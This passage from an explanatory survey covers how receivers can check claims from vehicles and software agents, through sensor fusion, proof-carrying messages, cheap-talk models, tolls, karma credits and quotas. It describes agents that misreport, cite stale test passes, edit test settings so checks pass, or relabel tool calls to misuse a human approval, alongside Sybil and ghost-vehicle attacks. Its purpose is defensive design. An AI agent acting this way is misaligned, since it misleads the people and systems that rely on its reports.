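A message from the pedestrian's own phone avoids the question of what another car can see, but a person can stop or turn suddenly, so physical limits rule out very little. Position errors also matter more. An error of two metres rarely changes what a driver should do about a car 200 metres away, but it can determine whether a pedestrian is reported on the pavement or in the road.

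The best evidence in these cases comes from a second observer with a different view. When five cars report the same pedestrian, four of the reports seem to waste space on a crowded radio channel, and the proposed European rules let senders omit such duplicates when the channel is busy. But a receiver needs those duplicates to check the first report. Ansari and colleagues recommend that standards bodies study this trade-off. The 2026 edition of ETSI's standard specifies how to report false status and hazard messages, but its annexes list no equivalent format for shared-perception messages.

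### Confirming or rejecting a ghost pedestrian

*Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) combines several vehicles' views by dividing the area into a grid and estimating the probability that each cell is occupied. Every cell starts at 0.5, meaning there is no evidence either way. Each report then updates the probability by Bayes' rule, according to how reliable the reporting vehicle's sensors are.

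Suppose that each car's sensors are right nine times out of ten, whether a cell is occupied or empty. Car A reports a pedestrian in a cell behind a van. The odds that the cell is occupied go from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 0.9. If car B can see the same cell and also reports a pedestrian, the odds rise to 81:1, or about 0.99. If B instead reports that the cell is empty, the odds fall back to 1:1. If a third car, C, also reports that it is empty, the probability falls to 0.1, so the pedestrian probably isn't there. The order of the reports doesn't affect the result.

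A car whose view is blocked provides no evidence for or against the claim. If ten cars fail to report a child behind a van, but none of them could see behind it, their silence doesn't suggest that the child isn't there. The method therefore has to work out what each car can see before it counts that car's silence. It can also use this to check car A directly. If the pedestrian that car A reports lies outside its own field of view, at least one of the positions it reported, the pedestrian's or its own, must be wrong.

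A cell's final probability is 0.5 whether it has one report for and one against or no reports at all. The difference matters to a driver because in the first case somebody may have seen a child.

When six vehicles shared their views in tests on a partly simulated roundabout, the system found 94% of occupied cells, up from 82% without sharing. The experiments varied the error in the vehicles' positions but not the honesty of their reports. This limits what they show about ghosts, because the mathematics assumes that reports are independent, and reports from colluding vehicles would violate that assumption.

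With the same numbers as before, three colluding cars that report a ghost pedestrian bring the odds that it is real to 729:1. One honest car that can see the empty cell reduces them only to 81:1, so the estimated probability of a pedestrian is still about 0.99. A simple majority vote would also accept the false report.

The attacker may not need accomplices, because a vehicle has several pseudonym certificates that outsiders cannot link to one another. ETSI warned in a 2020 study that one hacked unit could use several of them at once, either to support a false warning or to vote down a true one. In this kind of attack, called a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent senders. Phone apps that collect traffic reports handle these attacks better, partly because they can check a user's past reports. Vehicle pseudonyms are meant to prevent such checks.

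Receivers have some defences. Messages from one hacked unit tend to arrive from the same direction with similar strength, even if they describe cars on opposite sides of the road. Software can also try to link pseudonyms by following each sender's path, although this partly undoes the privacy that pseudonyms provide. A trusted camera at the junction would provide better evidence than any number of messages from unknown senders.

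Detecting a false claim doesn't always stop the attack. Ansari and colleagues describe an attacker who places ghost cars on the road and then sends a matching report of an emergency stop. The victim's sensor readings conflict with the messages, and because the car can't determine which are correct, it switches to a fail-safe mode. That may be enough for an attacker who wanted to disrupt traffic.

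### Proof-carrying messages between software agents

Agents can't use the laws of physics to check a claim that somebody approved a refund, because the claim doesn't include a speed or position. Bystanders can't see whether it is true either, so any evidence has to come from a record that somebody kept.

In October 2026, Ghosh published a design for such records called Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), in which the "proof" is an attestation. The design borrows from proof-carrying code, where a program arrives with a proof of its safety and the recipient runs a small checker instead of trusting the programmer.

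In the full version of the refund example, PCM handles three claims that the requesting agent makes to the payments agent: that a person called Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on order 81, that the refund software passed its tests, and that the requesting agent fetched the order from a certain web address.

1. Before the requesting agent uses any tool, it must go through a signer, a separate service that it cannot control. The signer holds all the keys. It applies a policy to each call and can allow it, flag it, refuse it or ask a person. When it asks Alice, it records both the question and her answer.
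2. Something then runs the tool. If the agent runs it and reports the result, the signer marks the record as the agent's own word. If a separate executor runs it and reports directly to the signer, the record counts as independent evidence.
3. The signer adds each record to an append-only log, which the agent cannot write to. It computes a digital fingerprint of each record, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. It signs that final fingerprint together with the number of records.
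4. The agent writes its message and attaches the records that support each claim. With each record comes an inclusion proof, the short list of other fingerprints needed to recompute the final one. A log of 9 records needs at most 4 of them, and a log of a million needs about 20.
5. The signer signs the whole message, but only in the name of the agent that asked. It adds the time and a random number so that nobody can use the same message twice.
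6. The payments agent's software checks all of this against signing keys that it already trusts. It does not need to contact the signer, and the check takes about a millisecond.

Each claim then receives one of three results. It is proven if the evidence is sound and an independent record matches the claim. It is unproven if the message includes no evidence, if the only evidence is the agent's own word, or if the checker cannot tell whether the record matches. It fails if the evidence is invalid or doesn't support the claim, or if the claim itself breaks the rules.

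The middle result separates unproven claims from false ones. If the requesting agent proves Alice's approval but attaches no evidence that the tests passed, the payments agent can rely on the approval and treat the claim about the tests as hearsay. But if somebody alters one character in a record's fingerprint, the claim fails and the software rejects the whole message.

An agent can't always avoid failing the check by leaving out its evidence. Programmers can write a test command that reports success whatever the tests find. A claim that names such a command fails the check even if an honest executor ran it.

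PCM currently recognises only four types of claim, all about events: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a web host, or that the agent wrote a file. It cannot prove that a customer is a child or that one job is more urgent than another, because no tool call would produce the evidence.

### An approval that can only narrow

Proving what Alice approved takes more than proving that she clicked a button. Agents name their own tool calls, so in an early draft of PCM, an agent could label a request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve the harmless request, and then cite her approval as evidence for a refund. PCM now requires three linked records, which show what the agent asked to do, what the signer asked Alice, and how she answered.

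Even a genuine approval may be for a different request. Alice might have approved a $5 refund when the sender requests $50. PCM therefore lets the sender claim that an approval covers the present request, and the checker compares the approval with the request. A payments agent can refuse any refund that lacks a proven claim of this kind.

PCM uses grants for authority that lasts longer than one request. Alice approves exact terms: refund requests only, order 81 only, at most $200, for one hour. The signer then issues a grant on those terms. A request for $120 falls within them, but the payments agent's software rejects a request for $500, however persuasive the accompanying text is. Alice cannot approve a grant for an agent she runs.

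If Alice allows it, the agent can pass on part of its authority. For example, to have a second agent handle the refund, it can ask the signer for a new grant with a limit of $150 that expires in half an hour. The signer issues the grant only if it keeps every original limit at least as tight. It would refuse a $50 grant that no longer mentions order 81, because that grant drops one of the limits. If *S*₀ is the set of requests that Alice's terms allow, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sets that later grants allow, then *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₀, so no sequence of agents can end up with more authority than Alice gave.

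The payments agent rechecks the entire chain, so it would catch a widened grant even if the signer issued one because of a fault. This also fills a gap in AP2, which does not yet cover passing a mandate between agents.

However, the limits apply to each request separately. Two new requests for $120 each would both fit within a $200 limit, even though together they exceed it, so the payments agent still has to track what it has already refunded.

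### What the payments agent still has to trust

PCM moves trust from the agent to the signer. Even if the language model, its instructions and everything it reads are compromised, a false claim doesn't become provable. But whoever controls the signer's key can invent records, approvals and grants. In the current version a single key signs all of them, so an attacker needs only that key to forge all three. Outside witnesses can co-sign the log, which makes it hard for the signer to show different histories to different people, but they don't check whether the first version of a record was true.

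The executors' records also have to be truthful, and even then they are evidence only of what they literally describe. A record that a test command succeeded doesn't show that the tests were any good. An agent that can edit the test settings may be able to make the command succeed without running any tests.

PCM's protection depends heavily on who operates the signer. Ghosh recommends running it on a different machine from the agents or under separate control. If two departments of one company share a signer, a hijacked agent in one will find it hard to deceive the other. Between companies, the signer may well belong to the company sending the claim, which can run a dishonest signer if it wants to exaggerate. PCM is therefore a much better defence against a confused or hijacked agent than against a dishonest business.

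### True records that are out of date

PCM does not rule out the stale evidence described earlier. If an agent cites a test pass, but the code has since changed and the tests have failed, PCM still marks the claim as proven because an independent executor did record the pass. This was the only kind of lie that PCM accepted in Ghosh's own benchmark.

The later failure is in the log too, but an inclusion proof for one record reveals nothing about the others.

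A receiver can partly protect itself by refusing old evidence. Ghosh advises judging the age of a set of records by the oldest one, since a sender could otherwise add a recent record to make the set look fresh. If the receiver knows when the code last changed, it can refuse any test result from before then. For a file, it can do a stronger check by comparing its copy's fingerprint with the one in the record, which would reveal any later change.

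For a later version, Ghosh has also designed evidence that includes every record from the cited event up to the message. This would stop the sender from leaving out a later failure, but each extra record would add roughly a kilobyte.

Approvals go out of date as well. If Alice changes her mind ten minutes after approving the grant, she cannot withdraw it, because PCM doesn't support revoking grants. The signer limits the damage by refusing to issue any original grant that lasts more than 24 hours.

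### Many observers or one record

The two kinds of evidence have nearly opposite strengths. A single observation on the road is poor evidence, because sensors make errors and a stranger's report may be false. But a crash happens in public, and several cars with different owners may pass it within a minute. Their observations improve the evidence without anyone's permission, and the sender can't choose who looks.

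A single PCM record is much stronger, because altering it without detection would require breaking the cryptography. But there may be only one, and it exists because somebody routed that tool call through a signer. If Alice approved over the phone, an honest agent has no record to attach.

Missing evidence is also more informative in some cases than in others. If a camera has a clear view of the place where a car reports a crash and shows only moving traffic, that is good evidence against the crash. If a software agent attaches no record of a failed test, the test may never have failed, or the agent may have left the record out.

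An agent that receives a claim can sometimes check it against an independent source. For example, the payments agent could look up order 81 in the shop's database, which the requesting agent doesn't control, and see whether the customer has already had a refund.

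## Third view: ask what the sender gains by lying

An agent that asks a shared computer cluster to run its job first may have no certificate, witness or database entry to support the request. Economists suggest looking instead at what the sender stands to gain, because a receiver that knows this can work out which claims the sender would make only if they were true.

According to *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), people routinely start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" In one example, Sally is applying for a job, and only she knows how able she is. The employer has a demanding post that suits an able person and an undemanding one that suits anyone else. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong post, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply believe her. But if the demanding post pays more and nobody can easily monitor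 performance, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

Commuters at a traffic light are like Sally in the second case, because they all want a green light however urgent their journeys are. Sobel (2007) gives the general condition in his lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, which is that talk conveys information only if senders in different situations want different responses.

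Many claims that software agents make to each other fall between these extremes. Suppose several departments of one company share the cluster, and each has an agent that submits its jobs. The payroll agent doesn't want the cluster to put off all other work for a job that can wait until evening, because the delays would cost the company money. But it cares more about payroll than about the other departments' work, so it wants the scheduler to treat its job as somewhat more urgent than it is.

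### A model of exaggerated urgency

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this intermediate case. In the cluster example, a job's urgency is a number *t* between 0 (it can wait) and 1 (it must run now), and every value is equally likely. The agent knows *t* and sends a message. The scheduler, which knows only the message, then chooses a priority *a*. Each side wants to keep its own loss small:

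- scheduler's loss = (*a* − *t*)²
- agent's loss = (*a* − *t* − *b*)²

The scheduler wants the priority to equal the urgency. The agent wants it to be higher by *b*, an amount that both sides know and that economists call the bias. Neither side's payoff depends directly on the message, so the message affects the agent only through the scheduler's response.

Suppose that *b* is 0.1 and the scheduler treats any number it receives as the job's true urgency. An agent with a job of urgency 0.5 wants a priority of 0.6, so it reports 0.6. If the scheduler learns to subtract 0.1 from every report, the agent reports 0.7. The agent can offset any discount by adding the same amount to its report, so it won't keep reporting precise, honest numbers.

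Farrell and Rabin argue that the agent's messages can still be informative if their meanings are imprecise. Suppose the agent can send only "low" or "high", and the scheduler responds with a priority of 0.15 or 0.65. An agent whose job has urgency 0.2 would like a priority of 0.3. It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but "high" would give it 0.35 more than it wants, while "low" gives it only 0.15 less, so it truthfully sends "low".

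### Why each interval is longer than the last

Whatever responses the scheduler uses, each agent picks the one closest to *t* + *b*. More urgent jobs therefore get higher responses, and each message covers an unbroken interval of urgency. The scheduler's best response to a message is the midpoint of its interval, because that minimises the average squared loss when all values are equally likely.

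An agent exactly on the boundary between two intervals must find both responses equally good. If it preferred the higher one, agents just below the boundary would prefer it too and would send the higher message.

Call the length of the lower interval *L* and the length of the upper one *M*. The boundary agent wants a priority that is *b* above the boundary. The lower response is *L*/2 below the boundary, so it misses the agent's ideal by *L*/2 + *b*. The upper response is *M*/2 above the boundary, so it misses by *M*/2 − *b*. These distances must be equal:

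*L*/2 + *b* = *M*/2 − *b*, which gives *M* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Since the agent is biased upwards, it will exaggerate unless the next message up overshoots what it wants by enough to deter it. Making the higher interval longer increases the overshoot because its midpoint is further away.

With a bias of 0.1, the second interval is 0.4 longer than the first. Together they cover the range from 0 to 1, so *L* + (*L* + 0.4) = 1, which gives *L* = 0.3 and puts the split at 0.3. The midpoints of the two intervals are 0.15 and 0.65. An agent at 0.3 wants a priority of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it is indifferent, as required. A third interval would not fit, because the second and third would have to be at least 0.4 and 0.8 long.

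An even split at 0.5 would not last. The scheduler would respond to "low" with 0.25 and to "high" with 0.75, so any agent with a job above 0.4 would do better by sending "high". Once the scheduler adjusted its responses, agents with jobs above 0.35 would do the same, then those above 0.325, until the split settled at 0.3.

The two messages help both the scheduler and the agent. If the scheduler had no information, it would give every job a priority of 0.5 and its average loss would be 0.083. With two messages, its average loss is 0.031, which is 63% lower. The agent's average loss also falls, from 0.093 to 0.041. Full honesty would reduce the agent's loss to 0.01, so the agent would benefit from committing to tell the truth before it knows how urgent its next job is. It has an incentive to exaggerate only once it has a particular job to submit.

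### When nothing gets through

The same arithmetic shows how many messages a given bias *b* allows. If there are *N* intervals and the first has length *L*, their total length is *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *L* must be positive, *N*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1/(2*b*). Two messages therefore require a bias below 0.25, and at 0.25 or above the scheduler can learn nothing from what the agent says.

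*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the values in the table below for biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The other rows follow from the same formulas.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Where the splits fall | Scheduler's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
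| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.078 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

Communication becomes nearly useless before it becomes impossible. At a bias of 0.24, only the least urgent 2% of jobs would arrive marked "low".

The scheduler may learn nothing even when the agent's bias is small. Suppose the agent sends messages at random and the scheduler ignores them. Neither gains by changing, since the agent's messages have no effect and the scheduler would learn nothing from reading them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists at every level of bias, including zero. A priority field could end up this way if every agent marked every job "urgent" and the scheduler's operators stopped reading the field.

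Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd when the two sides share a language and have little reason to mislead each other. Sobel describes a test that supports their intuition. An equilibrium passes if the least urgent sender does at least as well as it would if the receiver knew its true urgency. With a bias of 0.1, an agent whose job has urgency 0 wants a priority of 0.1. Babbling gives it 0.5, and the truth would give it 0, which is much closer, so babbling fails the test. The equilibrium with two messages gives it 0.15, which is closer still, and passes. Sobel cites two models that lead to this test under fairly mild conditions. In one, a few senders are always honest and a few receivers always believe them. In the other, lying itself makes the sender slightly worse off.

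### Two or three levels instead of a hundred

A priority field that runs from 0 to 100 lets an agent exaggerate by small amounts. If the bias is 0.1 and agents pursue their own interests, the scheduler can learn no more from such a field than from a choice between "low" and "high", although the reports look more precise. A field with two or three levels can be more credible because it rules out small exaggerations.

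The levels also need to be in the right places. At a bias of 0.04, the model allows four messages, but one of them covers every job with urgency above 0.51. The messages distinguish most finely among the least urgent jobs, although a scheduler would usually prefer to rank its emergencies. This happens because admitting low urgency goes against the sender's interest, which makes the admission easier to believe.

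To choose the levels, a designer has to estimate the bias, which may vary between senders. Buses in one fleet may report their delays fairly honestly to a controller that serves the whole fleet, while buses from competing operators may not. A coarse scale also doesn't help with commuters who want a green light however urgent their trip is, because if one of two buttons always produced a green light, they would all press it.

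These results depend on the receiver being unable to verify the message and the sender being unable to commit in advance to a rule for what it will say. Frechette (2017) uses these two features of cheap talk to classify models of communication. Economists have studied several ways to relax these assumptions, or to change the model so that sending a message lowers the sender's payoff.

### When silence is bad news

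Suppose a dispatcher grades every patient from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most urgent, and signs a record of the grade. An ambulance crew can show the record to a traffic-light controller or keep it private, but cannot alter it. If all five grades are equally common, the controller might at first assume that a crew that shows no record has an average patient, a grade 3.

Crews with a 4 or 5 then gain by showing their records. That leaves only grades 1 to 3 among the silent crews, so the controller lowers its estimate for them to 2. Crews with a 3 now gain by showing theirs, and the estimate drops to 1.5. Crews with a 2 then show theirs too. In the end only crews with a 1 stay silent, and the controller correctly treats silence as a 1.

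Economists call this argument unravelling. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed it for sellers who know more about their products than their customers do. Milgrom's buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that these models differ from cheap talk because the sender can withhold information but cannot lie.

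Sobel shows that if every sender can prove its job is at least as urgent as it really is, the receiver must end up learning everything. A signed contract with a five o'clock deadline is roughly this kind of proof. But proof that a job is no more urgent than it really is creates no new equilibria, because few senders mind if the receiver overestimates their urgency.

This reasoning suggests how a receiver can handle the agent that cites an old test pass and leaves out a later failure. If the receiver knows that every test run creates a record, it can ask for the latest one and treat a refusal as a sign of failure.

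But unravelling works only if the receiver knows that the sender has something to show. The father driving an injured child to hospital has no dispatcher's grade, and an agent may have no record of an approval given by phone. A receiver that took their silence as a sign of an unfavourable record would be wrong. If it gave silent senders the benefit of the doubt, senders with unfavourable records could benefit by staying silent too. The pressure to disclose also affects senders with good reasons for privacy, such as a patient who would rather not share a medical record with a traffic-light system.

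### Signals that cost liars more

The father could still make himself credible by doing something a commuter would not want to copy. Suppose the last kilometre before a hospital has a lane that leads only to the emergency department, and the traffic lights favour cars in that lane. The father loses nothing by using it, because he is going there anyway. A commuter might save two minutes at the lights but lose ten getting back to the main road. The controller can therefore give cars in the lane priority without asking for an explanation.

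The economist Michael Spence analysed signals of this kind in the 1970s. In the version that Farrell and Rabin describe, an able job applicant gets more education than a less able one would be willing to get. An employer can then infer ability from the education, even if it taught the applicant nothing useful. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains that such signals differ from cheap talk because they directly affect payoffs. Going to college, for example, costs the applicant something however the employer responds.

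Truthful senders must face a smaller burden from signaling than liars do, or benefit more from it. Designers can easily get this wrong with urgency. If a scheduler made agents show they were serious by waiting before it accepted an urgent request, the delay would hurt the most urgent jobs most. A long form would have the same problem. Even a signal that works can be wasteful, since honest senders may have to spend time or effort to distinguish themselves from liars. Designers can also impose burdens through payments, quotas and audits, which the next section covers.

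### Building credibility in order to spend it

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly have another reason to be honest, because lying now may make others less likely to believe them later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who is unsure of the sender's motives and can learn about them only from the sender's behaviour. The sender becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. This can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract, but it also gives a sender with bad motives a reason to behave well for a while. The paper describes when such a sender gains by exploiting its reputation.

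Suppose an agent saves two hours on each job when the scheduler believes it, and it expects to submit 20 more jobs. Its reputation is then worth about 40 hours. It would not risk that for a lie that saves 10 hours, but it might for one that saves 50. When only four jobs remain, its reputation is worth eight hours, so the lie that saves 10 becomes worthwhile.

A receiver should therefore be careful about extrapolating from small claims to large ones. An agent that has truthfully reported approvals for a hundred $10 refunds has shown that it doesn't lie for $10, but this is much weaker evidence of what it would do for $10,000. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies repeated cheap talk in which one side controls how much is at stake, and finds that when the potential conflict of interest is large, the stakes increase over time. A payments agent could similarly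 accept larger claims only gradually, although a patient liar would still have an incentive to wait for the larger amounts.

Reputation is of little use between cars that meet once and keep changing their pseudonym certificates. It works better for software agents that keep the same signing key for months, but an agent that can abandon a bad name and register a new one has much less to lose by lying.

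### People lie less than the model predicts

The main objection to this approach is that people in experiments reveal more than the theory predicts. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites several such experiments, including one by Cai and Wang from 2006. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) adds that this happens even when the two sides interact only once, so concern for reputation can't be the whole explanation.

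Farrell and Rabin describe a 1995 bargaining experiment by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman. Each participant had private information, and theory put an upper limit on how much they could gain from trade. Participants who could talk to each other exceeded that limit. Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they would gain by lying.

Receivers also depart from the theory. Lorè and colleagues cite studies in which receivers gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they gave them too little.

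If most senders are honest, a coarse priority field discards useful information. In the example with a bias of 0.1, the scheduler's average loss is 0.031 with two levels, but would be zero with honest reports on a fine scale. Coarse levels are therefore most justified where senders are likely to act strategically.

It is uncertain how far the human results apply to automated senders. A person who dislikes lying may accept slower service rather than exaggerate, and software that person writes may report honestly too. But a company that submits thousands of jobs a day can try different urgency values and keep whichever gets its jobs through fastest, without anyone deciding to lie. In tests by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, language models also revealed more than the theory predicts, though a later section considers whether that holds when exaggerating benefits the sender.

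## Prices, quotas and audits that make exaggeration unprofitable

A scheduler that can only read messages is subject to the limits of cheap talk. Most schedulers can also charge the sender, ration its urgent requests, or check some of its claims afterwards and punish the false ones.

Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*, give the example of a university whose labs share a computing cluster. If the university asked labs to rate their jobs from 1 to 10 and ran the highest-rated first, a self-interested lab would "always report 10".

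A better rating scale would not stop agents from exaggerating. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, cite a 1980 theorem by Hylland about single decisions with at least three possible outcomes. It shows that any rule that wastes nothing and always makes honesty the best strategy must amount to picking one participant at random and giving them their first choice. The theorem doesn't apply to a scheduler that charges money, links today's decision to later ones, or detects lies afterwards.

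### Paying for other people's delay

Suppose three departments each submit a one-hour job to the company cluster at the same time. An hour's delay costs payroll $60, sales $40 and research $10. Each department's agent reports its hourly cost, and the scheduler runs the jobs from the highest reported cost to the lowest. It then charges each agent for the delay its job causes the others. Without payroll's job, the other two would start an hour sooner, so payroll pays $40 + $10 = $50. Sales pays $10 because it delays only research, and research pays nothing because it delays nobody.

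The table shows what different reports would cost the sales agent.

| Sales reports | Place in queue | Cost of waiting | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | First | $0 | $70 | $70 |
| $40 (the truth) | Second | $40 | $10 | $50 |
| $5 | Third | $80 | $0 | $80 |

To overtake payroll, sales would have to pay an extra $60 to save an hour worth $40. If it dropped behind research, it would save $10 but lose an hour worth $40. Any agent in the queue gains from paying to move up a place only if an hour's wait costs it more than it costs the agent it overtakes. An agent therefore does best by reporting its true cost, whatever the others report.

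Junctions are harder because cars keep arriving, so a car that goes first may also delay drivers who have not reached the junction yet. In *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions*, Rey, Levin and Dixit (2020) simulated a million drivers at a four-lane junction. They found that charges based only on the cars already waiting were so low that drivers could reduce their total costs by overstating the value of their time. They proved that honest reports are best for drivers if the charge also includes the expected delay to future arrivals. In a three-lane example, a driver who values time at $7 an hour and faces one higher bidder and one lower bidder waits 1.25 seconds on average and pays 0.45 cents.

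To set charges that make honest reporting the best choice for drivers, the junction's manager has to know how often cars arrive and how the value of time varies among drivers. When Rey and colleagues used one average arrival rate for four lanes with different amounts of traffic, honest reporting was no longer the best choice in three of them. They also survey an earlier auction in which winners pay exactly what they bid, which gives drivers a reason to bid less than their time is worth.

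### Who can afford to go first

A driver's bid depends on income as well as urgency, so a wealthy commuter who wants to be home for dinner could outbid a father driving his injured child to hospital.

*CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) modelled 9,000 commuters on a road with a fifth of its capacity set aside as a fast lane. In one test, 20% of the commuters had high incomes and valued their time six times as highly as the rest. Under the optimal toll, the high earners took the whole fast lane and never queued. Everyone else queued for 37 minutes on average and was no better off than with no toll.

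Objections like this have delayed real pricing schemes. William Vickrey proposed congestion pricing for New York in 1952, but Manhattan began charging drivers only in January 2025, with a peak toll of $9 instead of the $15 first planned. Critics of American toll lanes call them "Lexus lanes".

The objection is weaker inside one company, which can give each department a budget to spend on priority. But the company then has to base the budgets on the departments' needs, which the departments have a reason to exaggerate.

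### Credits earned by giving way

Karma systems replace money with credits that nobody can buy. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) proposed one for pairs of cars that meet at a junction. Each car has a karma balance and bids some of it. The higher bidder goes first and gives its bid to the other car, and a coin toss settles ties. Suppose car A has 8 credits and bids 5, while car B has 6 and bids 2. A goes first and has 3 credits left. B waits, but now has 11 credits to use when a trip is more urgent.

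A driver who doesn't mind waiting should bid zero, because losing may earn some credits. Drivers in a hurry have a harder choice, since credits they spend now won't be available on a more urgent day, and the best bid depends on what others bid. Censi and colleagues therefore looked for an equilibrium, meaning a bidding rule that no driver would gain by abandoning while everyone else follows it. Their program started with an arbitrary rule and calculated the karma balances it would produce. It then moved the rule towards the best response to those balances, and repeated both steps until the rule stopped changing.

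In a simulation of 200 cars, each urgent half the time, the results depended on how much drivers cared about the future. Drivers who cared only about the present bid everything whenever they were urgent, which worked badly for the group. When a delay at the next meeting counted 85% as much as a delay now, the equilibrium came very close to the results of a central controller with access to every car's urgency.

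*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) compares this payment rule with one in which the winner's credits go into a common pot for everybody. Far-sighted drivers did about equally well under both. Short-sighted drivers did better with the common pot, because under direct payment many had no credits left when they urgently needed to go first. Drivers who value the future as much as the present hoard credits. They never bid more than one, so bids no longer help drivers take turns. A tax on large balances discourages hoarding.

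Karma can also replace tolls. In a version of the *CARMA* model where every commuter was in a hurry on 20% of days, bidding karma for the fast lane cut queuing by about 20% and travel costs by 30%, almost exactly the same reductions as under the optimal toll. When Elokda and colleagues gave commuters different incomes, high and low earners spent equal time queuing under karma.

These simulations assume that drivers find the equilibrium. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) tested this with people recruited online and reports that their main mistake was bidding too much in rounds when they had little need to win. Their behaviour was more predictable when they had only two possible bids, which is another argument for coarse priority fields.

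### Why serving the most urgent invites lies

A controller that always serves the more urgent of two drivers gets the best results if it can observe urgency, but drivers can easily exploit it if it has to rely on their reports. Suppose each driver has high urgency 10% of the time and reports it honestly. Each then wins half of their contests. A driver who always claimed high urgency would win 95%, beating the 90% of opponents who report low urgency and winning half of the remaining contests by coin toss.

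Karma removes the reward for exaggerating urgency. In one test in the karma-economy paper, Elokda and colleagues made a tenth of the drivers highly urgent half the time instead of 10% of the time. A controller with access to everyone's urgency gave these drivers priority in 68% of their contests. Under karma they won only 44%, while the other drivers won 51%, presumably because the frequently urgent drivers had to spread their credits over more trips.

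The credit system works well against a driver who exaggerates, but it is hard on a patient who needs hospital treatment every other day. The designers could give such people extra credits, but they would then have to verify who qualifies. Ambulances are better off using the certificates described under the first view instead of credits.

### Two urgent marks for twenty requests

A quota limits how often an agent can claim that a job is urgent. Suppose an agent submits 20 jobs a month, two of them urgent, and the scheduler gives it two "urgent" marks. Priority is worth $100 for an urgent job and $10 for a routine one. With unlimited marks, the agent would mark all 20 jobs, because even a routine job gains $10. With only two, each mark it uses on a routine job leaves an urgent job unmarked and costs it $90. The quota makes the agent compare its jobs instead of rating each one separately. *Overcoming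 Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) phrases the resulting question as "Which decision do you care more about?"

Their general result covers any number of agents and levels of urgency. Each agent must make its reports in the proportions in which its needs normally occur, and the scheduler treats the reports as true. The scheduler's rule must be efficient, meaning no other rule would leave some agents better off on average and none worse off. An agent then has no reason to swap the reports for two of its jobs, because the rule already favours it where it cares most. As the number of linked decisions grows, the results approach those the scheduler would get from honest agents. Groups of agents that coordinate their lies also gain almost nothing.

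The quota forces some lies. If each of the 20 jobs has an independent 10% chance of being urgent, exactly two will be urgent in only 29% of months. In 39% of months, fewer than two are urgent, and the agent has to mark a routine job because Jackson and Sonnenschein require it to use every mark. In the other 32%, more than two are urgent, so at least one urgent job goes unmarked. With 2,000 jobs and 200 marks, the typical mismatch falls from about 7% of jobs to less than 1%. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound in the original definition of approximate truthfulness and found that the share of forced lies still shrinks towards zero as the number of jobs grows.

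Uneven needs are a bigger problem. A hospital's agent may have five urgent jobs in 20 while an archive's agent has none. With two marks each, the hospital leaves three urgent jobs unmarked and the archive uses its marks on routine work. The scheduler could give the hospital five marks if it knew how many urgent jobs the hospital had, but if it has to ask, both agents have a reason to say five.

Jobs also arrive one at a time, whereas an agent in the basic model sees all its jobs before it assigns the marks. If the agent has used both marks by its twelfth job and the fifteenth is an emergency, the scheduler will treat that job as routine even though the agent's claim is true. An agent that saves its marks to avoid this may hold them too long and then use them on jobs that could have waited.

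The 2025 paper by Elokda and colleagues has a small example of when saving makes sense. Each driver gets one token, which admits them to a fast lane on one of two days. The lane holds half the drivers, and each driver has an even chance of being in a hurry on each day. Entry is worth *H* to a driver in a hurry and *L* to one who isn't. A driver who isn't in a hurry on the first day is most tempted to use the token when everyone else saves theirs, because entry is then certain and worth *L*. A driver who waits has an even chance of getting in on the second day, when entry is worth (*L* + *H*)/2 on average. Waiting is therefore worth (*L* + *H*)/4, which exceeds *L* only if *H* is more than three times *L*. Above that ratio, drivers do best to use the token on the first day only if they are in a hurry, whatever the other drivers do.

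Quotas can also help against senders that select their evidence. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) studies a receiver that decides in advance how often it will take each action, and uses the sender's evidence only to choose when to take each one. A sender that makes every case look strong doesn't get any more approvals. The receiver can use this rule without knowing exactly what the sender wants.

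### The arithmetic of audits

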